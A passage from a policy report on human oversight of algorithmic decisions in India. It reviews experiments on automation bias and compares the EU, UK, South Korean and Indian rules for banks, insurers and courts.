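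Another reply is that the people an algorithm replaces may be no better. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 default judgment requests. The court had rejected none of them, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. This is a good reason not to treat unaided officials as the ideal, but it doesn't justify an oversight policy that relies on ineffective checks, because the algorithm's mistakes would still go uncorrected.

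The fifth premise is about politics, so experiments on doctors and students cannot test it. It has some support from Telangana, where the state's top IT official responded to reports of wrongful exclusions partly by saying that staff personally verified such cases.

Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

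The second stage would be hard in India, where no public body has this job and thousands of offices might need its approval. It could reasonably apply only to large systems, such as a state's welfare database. The testing itself seems practical. Worledge and colleagues ran their experiment in a single four-hour session and paid each student with a $100 gift card and dinner. Much of the labour went into establishing the right answers, since three research assistants had to read each case independently, at about 14 minutes a reading. For 188 cases this comes to roughly 130 hours, which a state government could manage before putting millions of ration cards through a new system.

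### Changes to the task that help

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. However, *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Buçinca and colleagues found people rated such designs less favourably than ones that demanded less effort. Deciding first also takes longer, because the overseer has to work through the whole case.

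If officers in a ration office receive only files that the software has flagged, they know its answer before they open one. To avoid this, the department would have to mix in unflagged files and hide the flags until the officer had recorded a view. Alternatively, it could ask officers a smaller question, such as whether two addresses are the same, without showing them the software's conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives this second approach some support. On 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence, showing people its top two answers helped when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who answered separate parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

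Software can also make its output easier to verify. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can increase it otherwise. This fits the Los Angeles results, where the assistant pointed to the exact passage and the largest gains came on requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact. A link to the car's registration record would probably help a ration officer more than a paragraph on how the matching works.

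A display of uncertainty helped in a second Pakistani trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the rating and colour by averaging the output of three different language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the colours. The method also depends on a reliable signal, because a green light on a wrong match could make an officer less careful than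 no light at all.

The evidence for smaller caseloads is mostly indirect. In a newspaper interview about Google's blocking of Gmail accounts, Green said that tight schedules and long queues are one reason overseers fail (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure for half of the images. Under pressure, the pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often, but they relied more on the AI, and their answers were less accurate when it misled them. The Los Angeles students, who had ten minutes a case, caught defects that court staff with four minutes had missed. But the students also had a checklist that the court did not use, so the extra time may not be the reason.

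There is better evidence that corrections should be easy to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants who reviewed labels suggested by AI were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The finding about effort supports the earlier suggestion that officers should give a short reason whether they accept or reject a flag.

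General training in AI is not enough, since 20 hours of it did not stop the physicians in the first Pakistani trial from following bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. Knowledge of the work looks more promising. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more professional experience, and more confidence in their own unaided judgement, relied less on the AI. That is a correlation, and the mammography results show that even very experienced readers can go badly wrong. The Los Angeles students, both with and without the assistant, trained for 80 minutes on the legal requirements and practice cases, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the training contributed.

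Of these measures, feedback has the weakest evidence behind it, though overseers want it. The recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override. None of the experiments described here tested whether feedback would have helped them judge when to override. Without feedback, a ration officer who wrongly confirms a flag may never hear of the mistake, because the family may complain to another office or not at all.

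## How other countries' statutes and Indian bills word the duty

A statute can oblige organisations to give overseers the tools, training and authority they need, though it cannot make them attentive. Lawmakers abroad have mostly taken one of two approaches. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations to arrange oversight of risky systems, while Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains a looser version of that restriction. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, follows the approach of the EU's AI Act.

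| Provision | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Supplying a high-risk system | Understand, disregard, override and stop the system | How well the oversight must work |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Using a high-risk system | Oversee it with competence, training, authority and support | Time and caseload |
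| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides | A decision with serious effects, based "solely" on automated processing | Intervene when the affected person asks | How much human involvement avoids the rule |
| UK Act of 2025 | The organisation that decides | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Review the decision on request, and change it if necessary | "Meaningful", which ministers can partly define |
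| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Businesses that develop or supply AI | "High-impact" AI | Not specified | Almost everything about the overseer |

### What an EU provider must build in

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and deciding eligibility for public benefits. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment, but not if the system profiles people. Software that cancels a family's ration card because it links the family to a car would almost certainly be high-risk.

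Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify others for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
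- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it safely.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this wording alone, as the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text, shows.

The list is a good drafting model because it gives the overseer real power over the outcome and some of the knowledge needed to use it. If it had applied in Telangana, the matching software would have had to let officials reject a match, and officials would have needed enough information to interpret one. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight has to be "commensurate" with the risk, and a provider could argue that a person on the loop is enough even for a system that stops benefits.

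The duty on automation bias is the weakest item. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and it could claim to have done so by putting a warning on the login screen. Awareness may not change behaviour. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, yet wrong advice still misled them. A better duty would require the provider to show that typical users catch a stated share of errors planted in realistic files.

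*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why regulators might hesitate to require this. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete it without having effective oversight. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they cost more, and the results may not hold in another office or after a software update. The expense is easier to justify for a state's welfare database than for a small company selling a hiring tool.

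### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose an officer wrongly confirms 30 of every 100 false matches. If a second officer is equally fallible and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only nine. In practice the figure would probably be between nine and 30, because two officers comparing the same pair of photographs tend to be fooled by the same resemblance. It would be close to 30 if the second officer could see that the first had agreed. An Indian drafter who required two officers but left out the provision's word "separately" would therefore lose most of the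 benefit.

The EU AI Act's two-person check has a very wide exception. It does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match does the most harm. An Indian law with the same exception could leave Delhi Police's use of facial recognition unchanged.

Another provision partly fills this gap. When police use facial recognition on recorded footage, they may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This is close to a rule against arresting anyone without independent evidence, but the word "solely" could permit an arrest after an officer glances at the photographs and agrees with the match.

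### What an EU deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed.

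This division makes sense because the provider and the deployer control different things. A ration department can't add a reject button to software it has bought, and the software company can't decide how many files an officer gets in a day. The Act also treats a deployer as the provider if it puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. A state that bought a general record-matching product and used it to cancel benefits might therefore have to meet Article 14 itself.

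Neither article mentions time. An officer with 600 files a day could have a law degree, a week of training and written authority to reject any match, but only 48 seconds for each file. A court might read "support" as including enough time, but a deployer could just as plausibly read it as meaning a helpdesk. The Act expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The articles also do not forbid performance targets that penalise officers for overriding the system.

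Deployers are already choosing the least demanding reading of the duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams asked about Article 26(2) point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who is assigned to oversight, but not whether that person has ever rejected an output.

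### Duties that have not started

These duties have no track record because they do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the annex, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in certain products under EU safety law.

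The EU relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that spell out how to meet a broadly worded duty. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies have been working on standards for the AI Act since 2023, but the standards were not ready in time. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that legislators postponed the duties so that the necessary standards and support measures would be in place first. If India copied the Act's wording, it would adopt the word "effectively" without the standards meant to explain it.

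### Rules against solely automated decisions

The other, older model dates from 1978, when France barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU later generalised the idea. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision about a person that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a benefit or an online loan application.

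An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 may let a lender avoid the article by adding a token human check. If the lender's software refuses loans and nobody looks at the refusals, Article 22 applies, and the lender needs a legal ground and a way for applicants to reach a human. But a lender that hires a clerk to click "confirm" on 600 refusals a day can argue that a person takes part in every decision, so the article no longer applies. If that argument succeeds, applicants are worse off than if the lender had hired nobody, because they lose their right to human intervention and the clerk's check could not have helped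 them.

Regulators and courts have tried to close this gap by interpretation. European data protection authorities hold that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had argued that people reviewed its automated decisions about drivers. The court found these reviews to be only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

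In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings. The authority found no human intervention at all, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine resulted from a complaint that drivers made in 2020, so a driver who lost an account then waited six years for a ruling that Uber can still challenge.

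Dutch advice on Article 22, in the senate's records (Eerste Kamer, 2024), deals with a situation very like Telangana's. It would let a public body use software to select cases for checking without a specific law, as long as a person then meaningfully assesses whether the state should act. The body would need specific legislation if the computer alone decided the consequences. The official handling the case must know how the selection works and how it affects the final decision. An officer who knew that Samagra Vedika matched people partly by name would at least have known where to look for a mistake.

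### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Sometimes the software and the human step are at different organisations. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, that lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the bureau how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

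The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the score properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision and the lender that it did not know how the score worked.

The judgment places the duty on the organisation whose output determines the decision, even if another organisation formally issues it. It doesn't define how much reliance counts as "strongly". As with the Spanish police and VioGén, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the lender deferred to the bureau, and the bureau usually can't tell how the lender reached its decision. A statute could reduce this uncertainty by presuming strong reliance above a stated rate of agreement and letting the lender rebut the presumption with evidence of real assessments.

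The text of Article 22 may still change. The Commission proposed a rewrite in late 2025. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council adopted its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)).

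### Britain's attempt to define a real human step

A British minister admitted the weakness of "solely" when presenting the bill that replaced the UK's copy of Article 22. Organisations were unsure when they could automate decisions, which led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Under the new wording, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

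Britain made the definition clearer but also weakened the restriction on automated decisions. British organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old presumption against such decisions now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

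The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the definition in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person must have the power to change a decision before it takes effect, and must actually review it, take the relevant data into account and understand the system's limits. These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

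In one example from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. But the example omits how long the manager spent and whether they asked why the employee was late, the details that distinguish a real review from a mere sign-off.

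Recruiters seem to have trouble telling when a decision counts as solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the ICO's view that many of them are probably making such decisions with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The ICO had still not finalised its guidance by 13 November 2026, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the guidance as "forthcoming".

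The British Act also contains a poor model for the test. For the intelligence services, the rule on automation does not apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if the person never uses that opportunity. The Indian tax commissioner who wrote "Yes" on a form in 1966 could have refused, so his approval would have met this test. India's Supreme Court held him to a higher standard, so an Indian statute that required only an opportunity would fall below the country's own case law.

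Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying kinds of case in which there is or is not meaningful involvement. They could use this power to decide that approving decisions in bulk counts as meaningful involvement, or that it doesn't. In India, MeitY replaced an AI advisory within a fortnight, so a safer statute would set minimum conditions that ministers could add to but not weaken.

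### South Korea's short clause

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers human oversight only briefly. Article 34 includes human management and supervision among the measures businesses must take for "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including healthcare, hiring, loan assessment and public services. The science ministry can publish details of the measures and recommend that businesses follow them.

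The clause doesn't mention competence, authority, override or stopping. More seriously, it may not cover the organisation that makes the decision. The Act binds businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services, and treats those who receive the products as "users". A hospital or employer that buys a tool for its own work looks more like a user, although it controls the staff who would do the checking. Korean civil society groups have criticised the Act for this. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

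A short clause helps a government that is unsure what to require, because the ministry can improve the details without going back to the legislature. But the Act itself has to cover deployers, because a ministry can't use guidance to extend the law to organisations outside it.

### The Indian bill

India's Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025 is a private member's bill, a bill from an MP who is not a minister. Bharti Pardhi of the governing BJP introduced it in the lower house (Lok Sabha's *The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025* (2025)). Digital Policy Alert's *India* dates its introduction to 5 December 2025, and Mondaq's *Moving Towards Responsible and Ethical Use of AI* to 17 December. The earlier date is more likely because it was a Friday, the usual day for private members' business. Parliament has not passed a private member's bill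 since 1970, so this one matters mostly as a draft that others might borrow from.

The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025 is not much use as a draft on human oversight. It would cover developers, deployers and users, and would create an independent Ethics Committee to enforce standards (SCC Online, *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025*). It would impose penalties of up to 5 crore rupees (50 million) for unauthorised surveillance, discriminatory algorithmic decisions and failures of transparency (Thyagarajan, *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore*), but not for leaving a system without a competent overseer.

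A committee in Delhi can examine a system's design, but it can't review the case of a widow in Hyderabad before the state refuses her rice. The ban on discrimination might not help her, since a false match is not obviously discrimination against any group. The Bill does name deployers, so Parliament could add a duty like Article 26(2) without redesigning the Bill. The government has not yet published its own bill.

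### What would work in India

A positive duty to arrange oversight is the stronger model for India. A rule limited to solely automated decisions gives departments a reason to add nominal checks, and Indian departments already have plenty of officials to sign decisions. The DPDP Act also has no equivalent of Article 22 for India to build on. But the British test of meaningful involvement is worth borrowing to define what counts as performing the duty. A department that failed the test would then be in breach, instead of merely falling under a different set of rules.

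India's lack of European-style certification bodies is less of an obstacle than it seems. In the EU, independent bodies certify medical devices and some other products, but providers assess their own systems for most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring and welfare. India also has laboratories that test software and devices, including MeitY's testing directorate, though no statute makes them responsible for certifying human oversight. India mainly lacks a detailed standard to test against and an authority with the power to demand the evidence.

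For government systems, the purchase contract could secure much of this. A state could refuse to pay for matching software until officials had tried it on files with known errors and the vendor had supplied a working reject function, access to the source records and usable logs. The central government could make such terms a condition of funding. Vendors would have to accept them to win the business, whereas Amnesty, an outsider, could not afford access to Posidex's software. The weak point is the officials, many of whom lack the knowledge to evaluate AI purchases, according to the government's own Guidelines. For banks, the RBI can already inspect lenders and has begun writing its own oversight requirements.

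The EU's deployer duties would work worst in the informal sector, where most Indians earn their living. A labour contractor, for example, might use a phone app to choose 20 workers each morning from a ranked list. If India copied Article 26(2), the contractor would have to assign oversight to someone with competence, training, authority and support. The contractor is the only candidate, but has no training, cannot see how the app ranks people, needs to fill a truck by seven o'clock and will not be visited by an inspector.

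Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, if small users draw strongly on the app's ranking, the law can treat the ranking as the app company's decision and make that company responsible for the human check. The company could employ people to examine sudden drops in a worker's rank, or to approve removals from the app before they take effect. A regulator can find the company, which also has the data. The transfer would have to depend on the deployer's size and its actual control over the system, to stop large deployers from passing their duties to a vendor.

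A duty triggered only by decisions with legal effects would miss a day labourer whom the app ranks last, because the labourer was promised no work and so has usually lost no legal right. The European phrase "similarly significantly affects" would cover the lost chance of work. So would a test based on livelihood, which an Indian court would find more familiar.

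## What Indian regulators of banking, courts and medicine now require

India has no general statutory duty of human oversight of AI, but the Reserve Bank has now described such a duty in some detail for the institutions it supervises. It released a draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* on 24 June 2026 and issued the final text on 3 December. Judges and doctors already had a duty to decide for themselves, and the rules on AI in courts and medicine build on it.

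The draft guidance covers eleven kinds of institution, listed in the announcement by RBI (2026), including commercial and co-operative banks, non-bank lenders and credit bureaus. Covering the bureaus is useful because, if a loan officer always follows a bureau's score, the bureau is accountable for its scoring model and the bank for relying on it. Neither could avoid responsibility by shifting it to the other, as SCHUFA tried to do in Germany.

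The RBI also defined "model" broadly in the draft. A spreadsheet counts if staff use it to set interest rates, even if the bank doesn't think of it as a model. But the paragraphs on human oversight apply only to AI models. The RBI didn't define AI in the draft and instead asked each lender to define the scope of its AI models. If a lender's system refuses loans by applying a fixed set of rules, the lender could take this as permission to classify the system as ordinary software, which would need validation but no overseer.

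### What a lender should arrange

EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* summarises the final text, which keeps the core of the draft. The last three rows of the table come only from the draft. EconoTimes does not mention them, so the RBI may have changed them.

| Subject | What the lender should do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight arrangements | Establish "robust" human oversight of AI models | Draft and final text |
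| Override and stop controls | Enable people to override, suspend or deactivate a model | Draft and final text |
| Review of outputs | Have people look for anomalies in the model's outputs and decisions | Draft and final text |
| Overseers' attention | Address automation bias, over-reliance and decision fatigue | Draft and final text |
| High-risk models | Obtain approval from the board's risk management committee | Draft and final text |
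| Bought-in models | Answer for their outcomes and validate them independently | Draft and final text |
| Overseers' expertise | Use people who understand the model and can challenge it | Draft |
| Learning from experience | Review overrides, incidents and near misses periodically | Draft |
| Customers | Let anyone dealing with an AI system switch to a person on request | Draft |

In the draft, the RBI asked for "human-in-command arrangements" and gave human in the loop and human on the loop as examples. This use of "human in command" is looser than usual and leaves an important choice to the lender. One lender might have an officer approve each refusal, while another might let the software refuse people and have an analyst watch a dashboard.

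The draft was clearer on stop controls, calling for "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". An override changes one outcome, whereas suspension or deactivation stops the model for everyone. A lender that stops its model needs another way to process applications, and the RBI asked lenders to plan for this, for example by having staff take over. Manual processing will work only if the lender still employs people who can assess a loan without the software.

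Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias. The RBI went further by adding decision fatigue, which can affect an officer who has already reviewed several hundred files. However, it only asked lenders to consider these risks, and it set no limit on caseload. A lender could send its officers on a course about fatigue, record that it had considered the risk, and leave their workload unchanged.

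The draft required overseers to understand how the model functions and to be able to "effectively challenge, override, or escalate" problems. This is much better than merely requiring lenders to appoint somebody, but the word "or" could let a lender give its overseers only the power to escalate, and an applicant who needs money for a hospital bill can't wait a week for a manager's reply. The draft also put more weight on knowing the model than on knowing the borrowers. If a street vendor's income drops every monsoon and the software treats the drop as a sign of trouble, an officer who knows the trade would spot the mistake sooner than one who knows statistics.

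One of the draft's best provisions covers near misses, which are mistakes that someone catches before they do harm. If an officer notices that the software has read a salary of 60,000 rupees as 6,000, correcting the file helps one applicant, but recording the mistake lets the lender look for others whose salaries the software misread. Recording mistakes also gives the lender a reason to treat overrides as information about the software, though nothing in the draft prevents managers from penalising officers who override it too often.

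### Who approves the riskiest models

A lender's board approves the overall framework for managing models. The board's risk management committee reviews the validation report on each high-risk model and decides whether the lender may use it. ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026) says the draft makes the board responsible for AI-driven decisions, but the full board need not approve each model. A smaller committee is probably better for reviewing models, since it has more time to read a technical report.

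Each lender decides which of its models are high-risk, and should consider how much a model matters to the business and to consumers, and how complex it is. The RBI warned lenders not to let one factor cancel out another, so a simple model that decides who gets a loan should not get a low rating just because it is simple. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, told ThePrint that the RBI should instead classify lending and underwriting algorithms as high-risk at every lender. Garg also wanted common tests for explainability and for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change.

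Garg is right about the ratings. Software that can refuse someone a loan shouldn't get closer scrutiny at one bank than at another because their risk departments disagree. A common rating would also make lenders less tempted to understate a model's autonomy. Under the draft, lenders should consider how far they rely on an AI model and how much autonomy it has. A lender could add a clerk who confirms every output and then argue that the model has little autonomy, which might lower the model's rating and keep it from going to the committee. Because the draft lists reliance separately, an inspector could reply that a lender whose clerk never disagrees with the model evidently relies on it heavily.

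The RBI asked the lender's risk committee to oversee bought-in models more closely, whatever their risk rating. The lender must validate the model itself even if the vendor supplies a certificate. DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary by an Indian industry body, lists the contract terms: enough technical documentation to validate the model, audit rights for both the lender and the RBI, and arrangements for leaving the vendor. If the vendor won't disclose enough about an AI model, the lender should reduce the risk in other ways, such as restricting the model's use.

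A large bank can insist on these terms, but a small co-operative bank that wants to use a foreign company's language model has much less bargaining power. It may have to choose between using the model without proper access and going without it. The guidance points towards going without it, at least for important decisions.

### A lender that follows the guidance and reads no files

Suppose a lender's software rejects personal loan applications without anyone looking at them. The risk committee has approved the model. Three analysts examine a sample of decisions every month, can switch the model off, and report their overrides and near misses to senior managers. The lender has trained them to recognise automation bias and rotates their duties to prevent fatigue.

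This lender could plausibly claim to follow every paragraph on human oversight. Its arrangements are also useful, because the analysts might discover that the model refuses too many women or has stopped working properly since interest rates rose. But if the model wrongly refuses an applicant, nobody checks the decision unless that applicant's file happens to be in the sample.

The customer's option of human assistance doesn't fill this gap. The RBI attached it to models that interact with customers, such as chatbots. A refused applicant could use it to reach a call-centre employee, who might only read out the refusal. The draft gave applicants no right to human review, in which someone with the power to approve the application would look at it afresh. It did ask lenders to handle complaints about "consumer facing" models, but a lender might argue that a credit model running in the background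 isn't consumer facing.

One provision comes closer to a check on individual decisions. If a lender can't fully explain an AI model, it should have ways to "verify and corroborate model outputs prior to their use", along with other controls. For an opaque credit model, this could mean an officer comparing each refusal with the applicant's bank statements. But the RBI did not require a person to verify the outputs, so a lender might use a second model, which could share the first one's faults.

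The draft also said that lenders should not use any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every credit model, because they all sometimes reject people who would have repaid. Lenders will have to interpret the rule more narrowly, and each can decide how.

### The committee behind the guidance

The RBI first addressed only the models lenders use to select, score and price borrowers, in an August 2024 draft circular titled *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*. In December 2024 it announced a committee on AI in finance, chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The committee's August 2025 report set out a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, or FREE-AI. The national AI Governance Guidelines took their seven sutras from this report, and Balaraman Ravindran worked on both documents.

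The committee's version of "People First" gives humans final authority and the power to override AI. The sutra on accountability makes institutions responsible for the outcomes of their AI, however autonomous the system is. The committee recommended human oversight especially for medium-risk and high-risk uses, and asked lenders to define in advance which tasks AI could perform by itself. It also wanted people to be able to shut down a system instantly if it threatened significant harm.

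In the RBI's surveys for the report, conducted between February and May 2025, only 127 of 612 institutions were using or developing AI, mostly in simple forms such as fixed rules. Of these 127, 28% (about 36) had a human in the loop, 18% (about 23) kept audit logs and 14% conducted regular audits. Many may have improved since, but a lender without logs cannot review its overrides or near misses, so keeping records will be the first expense for most of them.

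The committee was sometimes more specific than the RBI's later draft. It gave credit underwriting as an example of a high-risk use, and chatbots and fraud detection as examples of medium risk. The draft contained no such examples, so Garg's proposal would partly restore what the committee had suggested. The committee also proposed that people periodically check a sample of AI decisions, for example 1%, to detect a model that has worsened unnoticed. The draft included a periodic review but suggested no sample size.

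A random 1% sample will usually reveal a common fault but can miss a rare one. If a lender decides 100,000 applications and gets 2,000 wrong, a random sample of 1,000 files will contain about 20 of the mistakes. Competent reviewers would probably notice a problem, but the other 1,980 wrong decisions would stand until the lender traced them. If the fault affects only 100 applicants from one town, there is about a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them. The lender would do better to sample refusals more heavily than approvals and to include files from every district.

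The committee was less protective of small borrowers. It wanted regulators to lower compliance expectations for AI lending that reaches people without a credit history, such as loans under 100,000 rupees, if lenders kept basic safeguards. Expensive checks could make a 5,000-rupee loan unprofitable and leave the borrower dependent on a moneylender. But lenders have the least information about first-time borrowers, which makes mistakes about them more likely, and these borrowers are less able to challenge a refusal. The June draft had no exemption for small loans, although it let lenders adjust their arrangements to the scale and risk of their business.

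### How far the guidance binds a lender

The RBI can issue binding Directions under the Banking Regulation Act, 1949, and penalise banks that disobey them, but it chose to issue guidance instead. Almost every requirement in the draft used the word "should", and the RBI described the document as intended to "assist" lenders. Under the draft, a Direction prevails over the guidance if the two conflict.

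The guidance will still have some practical effect because the RBI inspects the institutions it addresses. An inspector can ask for the list of models, the committee's approvals and the record of overrides, which gives banks a reason to keep them. In August 2026 the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told a banking conference that final accountability for a decision lies with the bank and not the algorithm (Raj 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*, in Hindi). He also expects human oversight to remain critical as banks adopt AI, according to Business Today's *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (2026).

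The guidance is much less useful to a refused borrower than to an inspector. It is worded as what lenders "should" do, so a court would probably not let the borrower enforce it. The RBI's existing digital lending rules are firmer and require lenders to assess creditworthiness in a way that others can audit. This preserves evidence of how the lender reached a decision, but it doesn't require a person to be involved in making it.

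Guidance was a defensible first step because the RBI had to write for both the State Bank of India and rural co-operatives, and nobody yet knows which oversight arrangements work best in a loan office. EconoTimes reports that further AI requirements may follow, with no timetable. Meanwhile, the RBI could collect lenders' records of overrides and errors, then turn the measures that work into Directions.

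### An insurance rule that predates the debate on AI

Health insurance rules, unlike the banking guidance, already require a human decision before an adverse outcome. In its 2024 master circular on health insurance, the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) prohibited insurers from rejecting a claim without the approval of their product management committee or a three-member claims review committee. The insurer must also tell the policyholder which policy terms it relied on.

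IRDAI did not write this rule for AI, but it applies however the insurer identified the claim. If software flags a hospital bill as suspicious, the insurer cannot lawfully reject the claim on that flag alone. Payments don't need this approval, so the insurer can pay simple claims quickly and keep its senior staff for rejections. This is like checking ration card cancellations but not every card.

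The rule doesn't set a minimum time for the committee to spend on a claim. Three people who approve 200 rejections in an afternoon would have little time to examine each one, like the tax commissioners who approved 85 assessments in a day. The committee members also work for the company, which keeps the money if they approve the software's rejection. Because the rule concerns rejection, it may not prevent software from reducing a payment without the committee's involvement.

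### Judges

The Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy on AI tools applies to judges in the state's district courts, their staff, and the interns and law clerks who work with them. They may not use AI to reach findings, decide on relief, or produce an order or judgment. They may use approved tools for limited tasks, such as translation, but a translator or judge must verify the result. Courts must also record each use of AI, including the tool and how a person checked its output.

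Kerala's policy bars judges from using AI even to help make a decision, whereas a bank could lawfully automate one. The policy is also more binding than the RBI's guidance, because the Constitution gives High Courts control over the district courts in their states, and anyone who breaks the policy may face disciplinary action.

Enforcing the ban is harder. A judge might ask an approved tool to translate a witness statement, and the tool might leave out a sentence that supports the defence. The judge would then reach a finding by their own reasoning but from incomplete evidence. The requirement to verify translations addresses this case well if someone compares the whole translation with the original. But a court with one translator and hundreds of pages to translate will be tempted to check only a few passages.

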